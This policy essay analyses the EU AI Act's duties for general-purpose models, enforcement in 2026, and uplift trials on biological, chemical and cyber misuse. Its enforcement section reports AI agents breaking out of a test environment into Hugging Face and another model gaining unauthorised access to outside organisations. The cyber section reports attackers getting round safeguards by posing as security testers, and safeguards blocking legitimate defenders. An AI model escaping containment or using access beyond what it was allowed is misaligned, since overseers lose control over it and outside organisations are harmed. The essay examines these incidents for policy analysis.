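Guidance from the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is about what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The criterion is only indicative, since a model above the threshold may be too specialised to count and one below it may be versatile enough. The guidance isn't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Still, the criterion is much easier to apply than Australia's "variety of purposes", and it excludes BERT, which took far fewer operations to train and isn't built to write text.

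Under Article 53, the developer of any general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request;
- give vendors the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

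Nothing on this list requires the developer to find out whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent or break into a hospital. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 53*, the documentation must cover the "testing process and the results of its evaluation". But the article doesn't require tests for dangerous abilities, so a developer that has never run them has no results to document.

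The duties are lighter still for open-source models. A developer is exempt from the first two duties, and from appointing a representative, if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage, lets anyone use, change and share the model, and makes no money from it. Only the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

For example, the sixty-person company's model is far above the threshold for a general-purpose model but below the one for systemic risk. If the model's licence qualifies, the company has only two duties before the would-be hacker downloads the weights. Both concern people whose work is in the training data, not the hospital.

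The exemption from appointing a representative is also a problem, because it releases small foreign developers from the one duty that would have given officials a contact in Europe. As a result, the EU's rule for every model is weakest for the models that are easiest to misuse. The argument for the exemption is that, if a representative were required, a student in Toronto who shares a model for free would not hire a lawyer in Dublin and might not share the model at all.

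A company that retrains someone else's model with more than a third of the original compute becomes a developer, but it only has to document its changes and any new training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the total compute that puts a new model in the top tier. So someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result will normally have no obligations under the model chapter.

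The paperwork required by Article 53 is meant to make the rules on uses work, not to stop a poisoner. The vendor of the hiring tool must show that its product is accurate and fair, and it can't do this well if it knows nothing about the model inside. In that sense Article 53 belongs with the use-based rules, even though the duty falls on the model's developer.

### What the top tier adds

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply from when the training run crossed the threshold.

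The Commission can also put a smaller model in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists some of the criteria, including the number of users, the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. This power partly addresses the problem that capable models are getting cheaper to train. DeepSeek-V3 would be in the lower tier unless the Commission designated it. But an official must first notice the model and gather evidence about it, and a model with published weights could easily have been downloaded thousands of times by then.

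Article 55 adds four duties for developers of top-tier models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Developers who publish a model's weights are not exempt. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and offensive hacking as risks legislators had in mind. Article 55 is the first provision in the model chapter that requires developers to do anything specific about them.

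Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so Meta doesn't yet have to meet the top tier's duties for Llama 3.1 405B.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little detail on what counts as an adequate evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

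The safety chapter lists four risks that a company must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber attacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For weapons, the company has to consider whether the model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use them, or significantly increases the damage they could do. The wording for cyber attacks is similar and includes finding software flaws automatically and writing code to exploit them.

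Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. For biological weapons it would have to:

1. describe the ways in which the model could contribute to an attack;
2. test the model with suitable methods, such as sets of expert questions, attempts to defeat its safeguards, or trials that compare people working with and without it;
3. compare the results with risk levels that the company has defined beforehand;
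4. add safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering questions and answers, or training the model to refuse;
5. release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria;
6. send the AI Office a report that explains the decision.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed. After release, the company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, and ten days for a death. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

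The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under the American state laws. But the AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can test the model, while California's officials mostly see what the company publishes.

Some of the Code's duties apply to how a company is organised rather than to its models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment requiring a developer to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that it is done. Those people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted such company-level duties, but a company in the EU has these duties only because one of its models crossed a compute threshold.

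The Code gives abuse material a much lower priority, listing it only as an example of other risks a company should consider when deciding whether its model has further systemic risks. The company may conclude that it doesn't. This question will never arise for most image generators. Stable Diffusion, a widely adapted open-weight image model from 2022, took roughly 5 × 10^22 operations to train, which is below even the threshold for general-purpose models.

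The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Xinhua's figure of more than 180 signatories is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

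Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from Article 55. It has to show that it complies in some other way, and the Commission decides whether that is good enough. According to the European Union's 2026 amendments, the codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a legal presumption that a signatory complies. The benefit of signing is mainly practical, because a signatory knows what the AI Office expects and the Commission has to take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

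### The simplification package of 2026

While the rules on models were coming into force, the EU delayed the heaviest rules on uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the high-risk requirements would have started. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and many governments had not set up their regulators.

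Under the final text, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Machinery moves out of most of the Act, and the Commission will write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Some older accounts still give the original date of 2 August 2026. Others describe a movable start that would depend on when the standards were ready, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and legislators later dropped.

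A less noticed provision exempts systems that are already on sale. A vendor that lawfully sells its hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and change little. The exemption may not help them for long, because AI products change often, and replacing the language model inside would probably count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

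Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, described the package in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release as extending timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture". That describes the text accurately, but in practice the EU will have enforced its model rules for sixteen months before any employer has to follow the high-risk rules on hiring. Although the law began as use-based regulation, it is for now stricter with model developers such as OpenAI than with a supermarket that uses software to sort CVs.

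The package also contains the ban on systems that make CSAM and a matching ban on systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both are now in force. A vendor may need safeguards even if its system has another purpose. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such material, so it may use a system that lacks safeguards for other purposes without breaking the rule.

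Legislators put this rule among the prohibited uses, but it also regulates how a company builds its technology. The suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, adding filters, and providing ways to report abuse. A vendor that rents someone else's model can add filters but can't easily clean the data, so it will have to ask the developer for a safer model or find another supplier. The ban has no compute threshold, and it carries the Act's highest fines. For abuse material, the rules on uses therefore do most of what one might have expected the rules on models to do.

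The distinction between a model and a system could still cause problems. A developer that publishes bare weights, with no interface, may argue that the ban doesn't apply because it has put only a model on the market. The text does tell regulators to consider how a company distributes its system, including by open-source release, when they decide which corrective measures are reasonable. If an image generator makes abuse material only after someone has heavily retrained it, the ban seems to cover anyone who offers the retrained version as a product, but not the original developer.

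### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from the developer of any general-purpose model, examine the model, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026) describes the same powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Officials had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026).

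In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

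The AI Office started by sending developers formal requests for information about safety, security and copyright. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents developers, so he was well placed to see the requests. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and puts the number of recipients at over thirty.

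OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, states that the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. By late November the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model.

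Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. But the duty to assess systemic risks extends to risks that stem from a model's development, and a developer's duties can begin as soon as a training run passes 10^25 operations. Reading the Act to cover the incidents makes more sense, because a model that escapes from a laboratory can do as much damage as one that a customer misuses. The Commission will probably have to defend this reading in court, though, and if it loses, the EU will have the same gap that the Medicare breach exposed in Australia.

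Capacity is another worry. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, about one for each company that got a letter. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. This matters because a developer that understates its compute avoids the top tier, and the AI Office would need its own evidence to prove otherwise. The office has at least opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for vendors who think a developer is breaking the rules.

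National regulators are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. National regulators will supervise most high-risk uses, such as the vendor's hiring tool. The AI Office supervises models and most systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as the sixty-person company's chatbot.

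### ChatGPT as a very large online service

In August 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law for online platforms and search engines. The DSA's heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, so OpenAI's begin in December 2026. OpenAI will have to assess and take measures against ChatGPT's systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and pay for an independent audit every year. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

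The trigger is the number of people the service reaches, not the model's capability or any particular use. This makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users. A chatbot that has sexual conversations with children, for example, does damage in proportion to how many children talk to it, regardless of its training compute. But the trigger works poorly for weapons, because one user is enough to cause the harm, and that user may prefer a small service with no safeguards.

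The 2026 amendments are meant to keep the AI Act and the DSA from interfering with each other. When an AI system is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine, officials are to look first at the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires. The AI Office keeps its power to investigate breaches of the AI Act. However, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a DSA auditor found that ChatGPT's safeguards against abuse material were poor, the AI Office might have to ask OpenAI for the same evidence before enforcing the ban.

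### Is the model chapter risk-based?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports regulating by risk but thinks the EU hasn't done it. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that the model chapter contradicts the rest of the Act, which was meant to match duties to the danger of a particular use. Under that chapter, a developer owes duties because its model is general, before anyone knows what it will be used for or whether it is dangerous. The stricter tier depends on the number of operations used to train the model, which he considers a poor indicator of actual harm.

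One reply is that a law can be risk-based without sorting risks by use. Risk is usually understood as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen raises both, whoever uses it. The Act's recitals likewise state that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach. The compute threshold is crude, but it creates only a presumption, which the developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate models below it. This reply seems sufficient for the top tier.

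It works less well for the lower tier. The information that developers give vendors can be defended as support for the rules on uses, but a copyright policy can't, because whether a developer respected a novelist's rights has nothing to do with the risk that its model will hurt someone. Ebers is right that the reasons for protecting novelists, though they may be good, have no place in a ranking of dangers.

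His criticism suggests that the EU should require less of ordinary models, but one could also conclude that it requires the wrong things. The Act already has a definition of a general-purpose model, a list of developers who received letters, and an office that can demand their documents. Legislators could add a short standard test for dangerous abilities to Article 53 and use the result, along with compute, to determine which models move to the stricter tier. Developers near 10^23 operations would object to the cost, especially those who publish weights for free. But their documentation for the AI Office would then include at least one result relevant to weapons or hacking.

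## Evidence on chemical and biological weapons

A standard test for every general-purpose model would be worth its cost only if some of the smaller models could help a person make a weapon. That depends on whether any models give uplift, meaning help beyond what other tools provide, and on whether only the most capable models give it. Researchers have studied whether models give uplift far more than they have studied which models do. Most of their trials concern biology, and nearly all used the strongest models available at the time.

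### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people of similar skill and randomly assign them to two groups. Everyone can search the internet, but only one group can also use an AI model. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders mark the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. If 10 out of 50 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 out of 50 succeed with the model, the people with the model were 1.5 times as likely to succeed. But groups this small give an imprecise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 3, so the model could have tripled people's chances or cut them by a quarter.

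The internet-only group is needed because much of the relevant science is already in textbooks and journals. Without it, a test can show that a model can provide some dangerous biological information, but not that the model helps anyone more than the internet alone would. The American state laws on frontier AI make the same comparison in their definition of catastrophic risk.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even publishing such a study might breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, or ask them for a written plan.

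A written plan tests what somebody knows, but carrying it out in a laboratory also requires choosing the right materials, handling the equipment, noticing when something has gone wrong and continuing for weeks. Even someone who succeeds in the laboratory does not yet have a weapon, because an attacker must also obtain restricted materials, make enough of the agent and release it. A model could therefore greatly improve people's plans while hardly changing the number who could carry them out.

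### Trials on paper

OpenAI and the research organisation RAND published the best-known early trials in January 2024. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students a set of written tasks about biological threats, and let half of each group use a version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND had small teams plan a hypothetical attack and found that using a chatbot made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. Its teams used public models, which often refused to help, so the trial tested the models' safeguards as well as their abilities. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

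The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 compares a model with experts, so it doesn't measure how much a model helps people, as an uplift trial would. The questions cover practical problems in virology, and a correct answer must identify every true statement in a list. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists who took the test, even though they answered questions in their own specialities and could search the internet. But o3 got only about 44 per cent of the questions right, against 22 per cent for the average expert. A novice who relies on such a model will often get bad advice and may not recognise it as bad.

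Anthropic's trial of the same year had a larger practical effect. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company asked novices to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous ability, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, including stronger filters on questions and answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took extra precautions with some of their 2025 models. These decisions show that the companies were worried and uncertain, which is a reason for caution, but they don't measure the risk.

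Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a broader trial on computer-based work. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours, and let one group use several leading models together. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

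Two other results from this trial make it harder to rely on human trials to set an upper limit on risk. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilful user might have got more help. About 90 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI had checked some AI-written protocols in a real laboratory, but the novices in this comparison only had to write the step-by-step laboratory instructions, not carry them out.

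### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Researchers next put novices in a laboratory to find out whether the novices could use AI to do work that would otherwise be beyond them, according to one of the researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial held in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represented the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. One group had access to the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual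 safety filters switched off.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference came closest to statistical significance in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and more people in the model group than in the other group completed each step in 21 of the 22 cases.

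After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no benefit, but a fivefold benefit is very unlikely for these novices using these models.

The low success rates weakened the trial. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish the core tasks. With so few people finishing, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds about two times in three. So the main result doesn't rule out that models helped, but it does show that any help was too small to get many beginners through the work in eight weeks.

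The participants' habits may explain part of the gap between this result and the paper trials. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded a photograph to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but were often wrong about which materials one of the harder tasks required. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert would have caught such errors and asked better questions.

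AISI reports that novices in its own laboratory studies succeeded at hard tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In Active Site's trial, heavier use didn't predict success at cell culture. AISI hasn't published enough detail to show why the results differ, so Active Site's trial deserves more weight for now. Its method is also easier to trust, because the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and the people assessing the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

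A large effect in the laboratory would not necessarily mean an equally large rise in attacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate is based on judgement, but doubling the risk would be serious even if it started out small.

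### Newer models and better-trained users

The novices in Active Site's trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Newer evidence comes mainly from system cards, in which companies describe their own models' tests and safeguards.

In April 2026, Anthropic ran two trials for its Mythos Preview model, one on a virology protocol and the other on a catastrophic scenario. The participants were biologists with doctorates. Those with a model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of their plans was fully workable.

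Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was less reassuring. The company treated the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

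This matters because trained people don't have the difficulties that stopped most of Active Site's novices. They can already handle the equipment and may recognise a wrong answer. There are far fewer of them, and few want to cause harm, but each would need less help to become dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an unresolved debate about whether AI mainly helps such people work faster or brings in complete beginners. The large laboratory trial studied beginners, so it doesn't show how much AI helps trained people, for whom a smaller amount of help could lead to more damage.

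### How little is known about chemical weapons

Governments and companies usually put chemical and biological weapons in the same category, but the evidence is mostly about biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risk. Both human trials that Anthropic listed for Mythos Preview were about biology, and Anthropic covered chemical risk in one section on evaluations and safeguards. There seems to be no public chemical equivalent of Active Site's trial.

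Most of the evidence comes from tests of knowledge. AISI gave models more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions on which experts scored 48 per cent. Models passed the expert score in biology in 2024 and were catching up quickly in chemistry. AISI also found that models gave better advice than experts on problems in laboratory experiments. These results make it likely that a model could explain a good deal of relevant chemistry, but they don't measure how much it would help someone who already has a library and a search engine, or whether a beginner could act on its advice.

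Results from biology don't automatically apply to chemical weapons. A virus can reproduce and spread from person to person, while a chemical attack needs enough material to harm everyone it reaches. A chemical attacker's main difficulty may therefore be getting the chemicals and handling them safely, and a chatbot may help less with that. This is a reasonable guess based on how the weapons work, but no published trial confirms it. A legislator who wants to bind developers because of chemical weapons is relying on precaution much more than one who is worried about biological weapons.

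### Smaller models and open weights

The trials provide little direct evidence about the hypothetical sixty-person company's model. Active Site's participants could switch freely between leading models, and Zhang and colleagues' participants also had a wide choice, so neither trial measured the effect of a small model alone. Nobody seems to have run a large human trial comparing small models with leading ones, although it would be the most useful experiment for choosing between a rule for every model and a rule for a few.

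The best substitute is evidence on open-weight models. These aren't necessarily small, but they are usually behind the frontier, and anyone can remove their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers judge such a model by its most harmful modified version, by training a copy to be as useful as possible for harm and then testing it.

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. That version still performed worse than OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers concluded that it might be slightly better at biology than other open-weight models but didn't substantially advance what was already available.

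Comparing a model with those already public is a fair way to judge whether one more release increases risk, but it can't show how much all the models together add to what people can already find on the internet. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could greatly increase risk without any developer having to report a large increase.

Open models are also only months behind closed ones. AISI puts the gap at four to eight months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at "only several months". Those figures are for general ability, and the gap in biology may differ. If they roughly hold, anyone could have downloaded a model as capable as those in Active Site's trial by early 2026, and the modest uplift measured there would no longer be limited to the customers of three large companies. Open models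 could provide the uplift that Anthropic fears from Mythos 5 within a year.

Training compute doesn't separate safe from dangerous models very well either. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in late 2024, took about as much compute as the sixty-person company's model. But none of this is evidence that the much smaller models people use to sort email or summarise meetings can help with a pathogen. Below some level of ability, a model probably offers almost no help beyond what a search engine provides. Researchers haven't found that level, and the compute needed to reach it may change from year to year.

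Specialised biology models are a stronger reason to look beyond the largest chatbots. The largest version of ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that developers of such models should still have to assess and reduce the dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one survey in which 23 per cent of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

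Specialised biology tools are mostly useful to people who already understand biology, which limits how many people could misuse them. That number may grow, because general-purpose AI agents can now operate these tools for less skilled users. Testing only the agent or only the tool would miss what they can do together.

### Why developers' results are hard to compare

Suppose that an official wants to know which of these results is the most worrying. The trials differ in nearly every way that matters.

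| Trial | People | What they had to do | With a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 trial | Novices | Write a plan | About 2.5 times the score |
| AISI | Non-experts | Write a feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Solve problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% |
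| Anthropic, for Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | Write a plan | A score of 0.64, against 0.37 |

AISI's 4.7 can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' 4.16, because AISI's figure is an odds ratio. If one in five people in its internet group had written a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54 per cent of the model group had done so, or 2.7 times the share. With the same odds ratio, that multiple would be smaller if more of the internet group had succeeded. A score twice as high also doesn't mean that twice as many people could carry out an attack.

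The EU depends on results like these because it lets developers choose many of their own methods. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that developers use different methods, comparison groups and report formats. The law and its Code of Practice allow this, so two companies could both comply and still leave the AI Office unable to tell whose model is more dangerous.

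Developers have also concentrated their evaluations on the version they sell to the public. Some give approved customers a version with fewer safeguards, and GovAI wants them to evaluate that too. In September, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology. An official couldn't tell from one result for the underlying model how much danger each version poses, because that depends on who can use it and what it will refuse to do.

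GovAI makes nine recommendations, including that companies report uplift in a standard format and decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a particular level of ability. It also found that outsiders can see little of how companies respond to worrying results after release. Detailed results in a standard format might help an attacker choose a model, but the AI Office could receive them in confidence, and a shared format doesn't require anyone to publish the test questions.

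Companies report their safeguards just as inconsistently. In June, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposed shared tests that would also count how often a safeguard blocks harmless questions. The AI Office may eventually have its own biological threat evaluations. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that the office had chosen it to develop them as part of a consortium. GovAI belongs to the same consortium, so it has some interest in promoting more testing, but readers can easily check its criticism against the table.

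### What this means for the four positions

The evidence on weapons best supports binding rules for the most capable models. The clearest signs of uplift come from models that were at or near the frontier when researchers tested them, and the developers of those models can afford expensive human trials. But if open-weight models catch up within a year, a rule for frontier models gives governments only months to prepare, for example by improving disease surveillance or the screening of DNA orders. A rule for large companies has the same weakness if a small laboratory catches up.

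The evidence gives little reason to impose heavy duties on every general-purpose model. Nobody has shown that a small chatbot helps a would-be poisoner more than a search engine does, though few people have studied the question. A short standard test is easier to justify because it costs far less than a laboratory trial. A high score for biological knowledge wouldn't prove that a model was dangerous, as Active Site's trial shows, but it would help a regulator decide which models to examine more closely.

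Active Site's result gives some support to use-based rules. If most beginners fail at the laboratory work, controls on materials and laboratories still protect the public. However, these controls apply to suppliers and laboratories, and have little to do with sorting AI systems into risk tiers. They are also weaker against a trained biologist with a legitimate reason to order the materials, and the newer system cards suggest that the danger from people with such training is growing.

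Model rules and use rules together can cover both the model and the materials, if the legislature includes the materials. The EU's high-risk list adds almost nothing against weapons, so EU protection comes mainly from the tests and safeguards required for models with systemic risk. It makes sense to put the strictest duties on those models, but compute is a poor way to identify a dangerous biology model. If the Commission can't move a model like ESM3 into the systemic-risk category, its developer can comply with every rule for models without testing whether the model could help someone design a pathogen.

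## Evidence on cyber attacks

Developers can't keep hacking ability out of a model as easily as knowledge of dangerous biological viruses. They can leave papers on those viruses out of the training data, and most customers won't notice, but a model that understands a program well enough to repair it usually understands it well enough to break it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to general skill at coding and reasoning, which customers pay for.

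### One skill, two kinds of user

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed, such as copying files. Defenders also have to find flaws in order to repair them, and many want exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A rule that made every model refuse to write exploits would therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

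AI models' safeguards have failed to stop attackers and have also blocked defenders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to spy on organisations. The hackers got round the model's training by posing as employees of a security firm running legitimate tests. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face tried to use American models to investigate a break-in, but the models' safeguards stopped them. The news site Forkast says this was because the safeguards could not distinguish the defender from the attacker. According to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, the staff had to rely on GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

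Safeguards based only on the content of a request will keep blocking some legitimate security work and allowing some attacks, so developers have started to check who is asking. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, and those who qualify can have fewer requests blocked. A law could require such checks, much as banks must verify their customers, but it would then have to distinguish between users as well as models. The checks do not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

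### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Through this programme, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. It expected other developers' models to catch up soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

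The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

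Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos Preview sound formidable, so outside reviews are more useful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into a single index; most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits. Scores had risen fairly steadily since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equally good, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

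Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The curl library, among the most heavily audited code in the world, is a difficult test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

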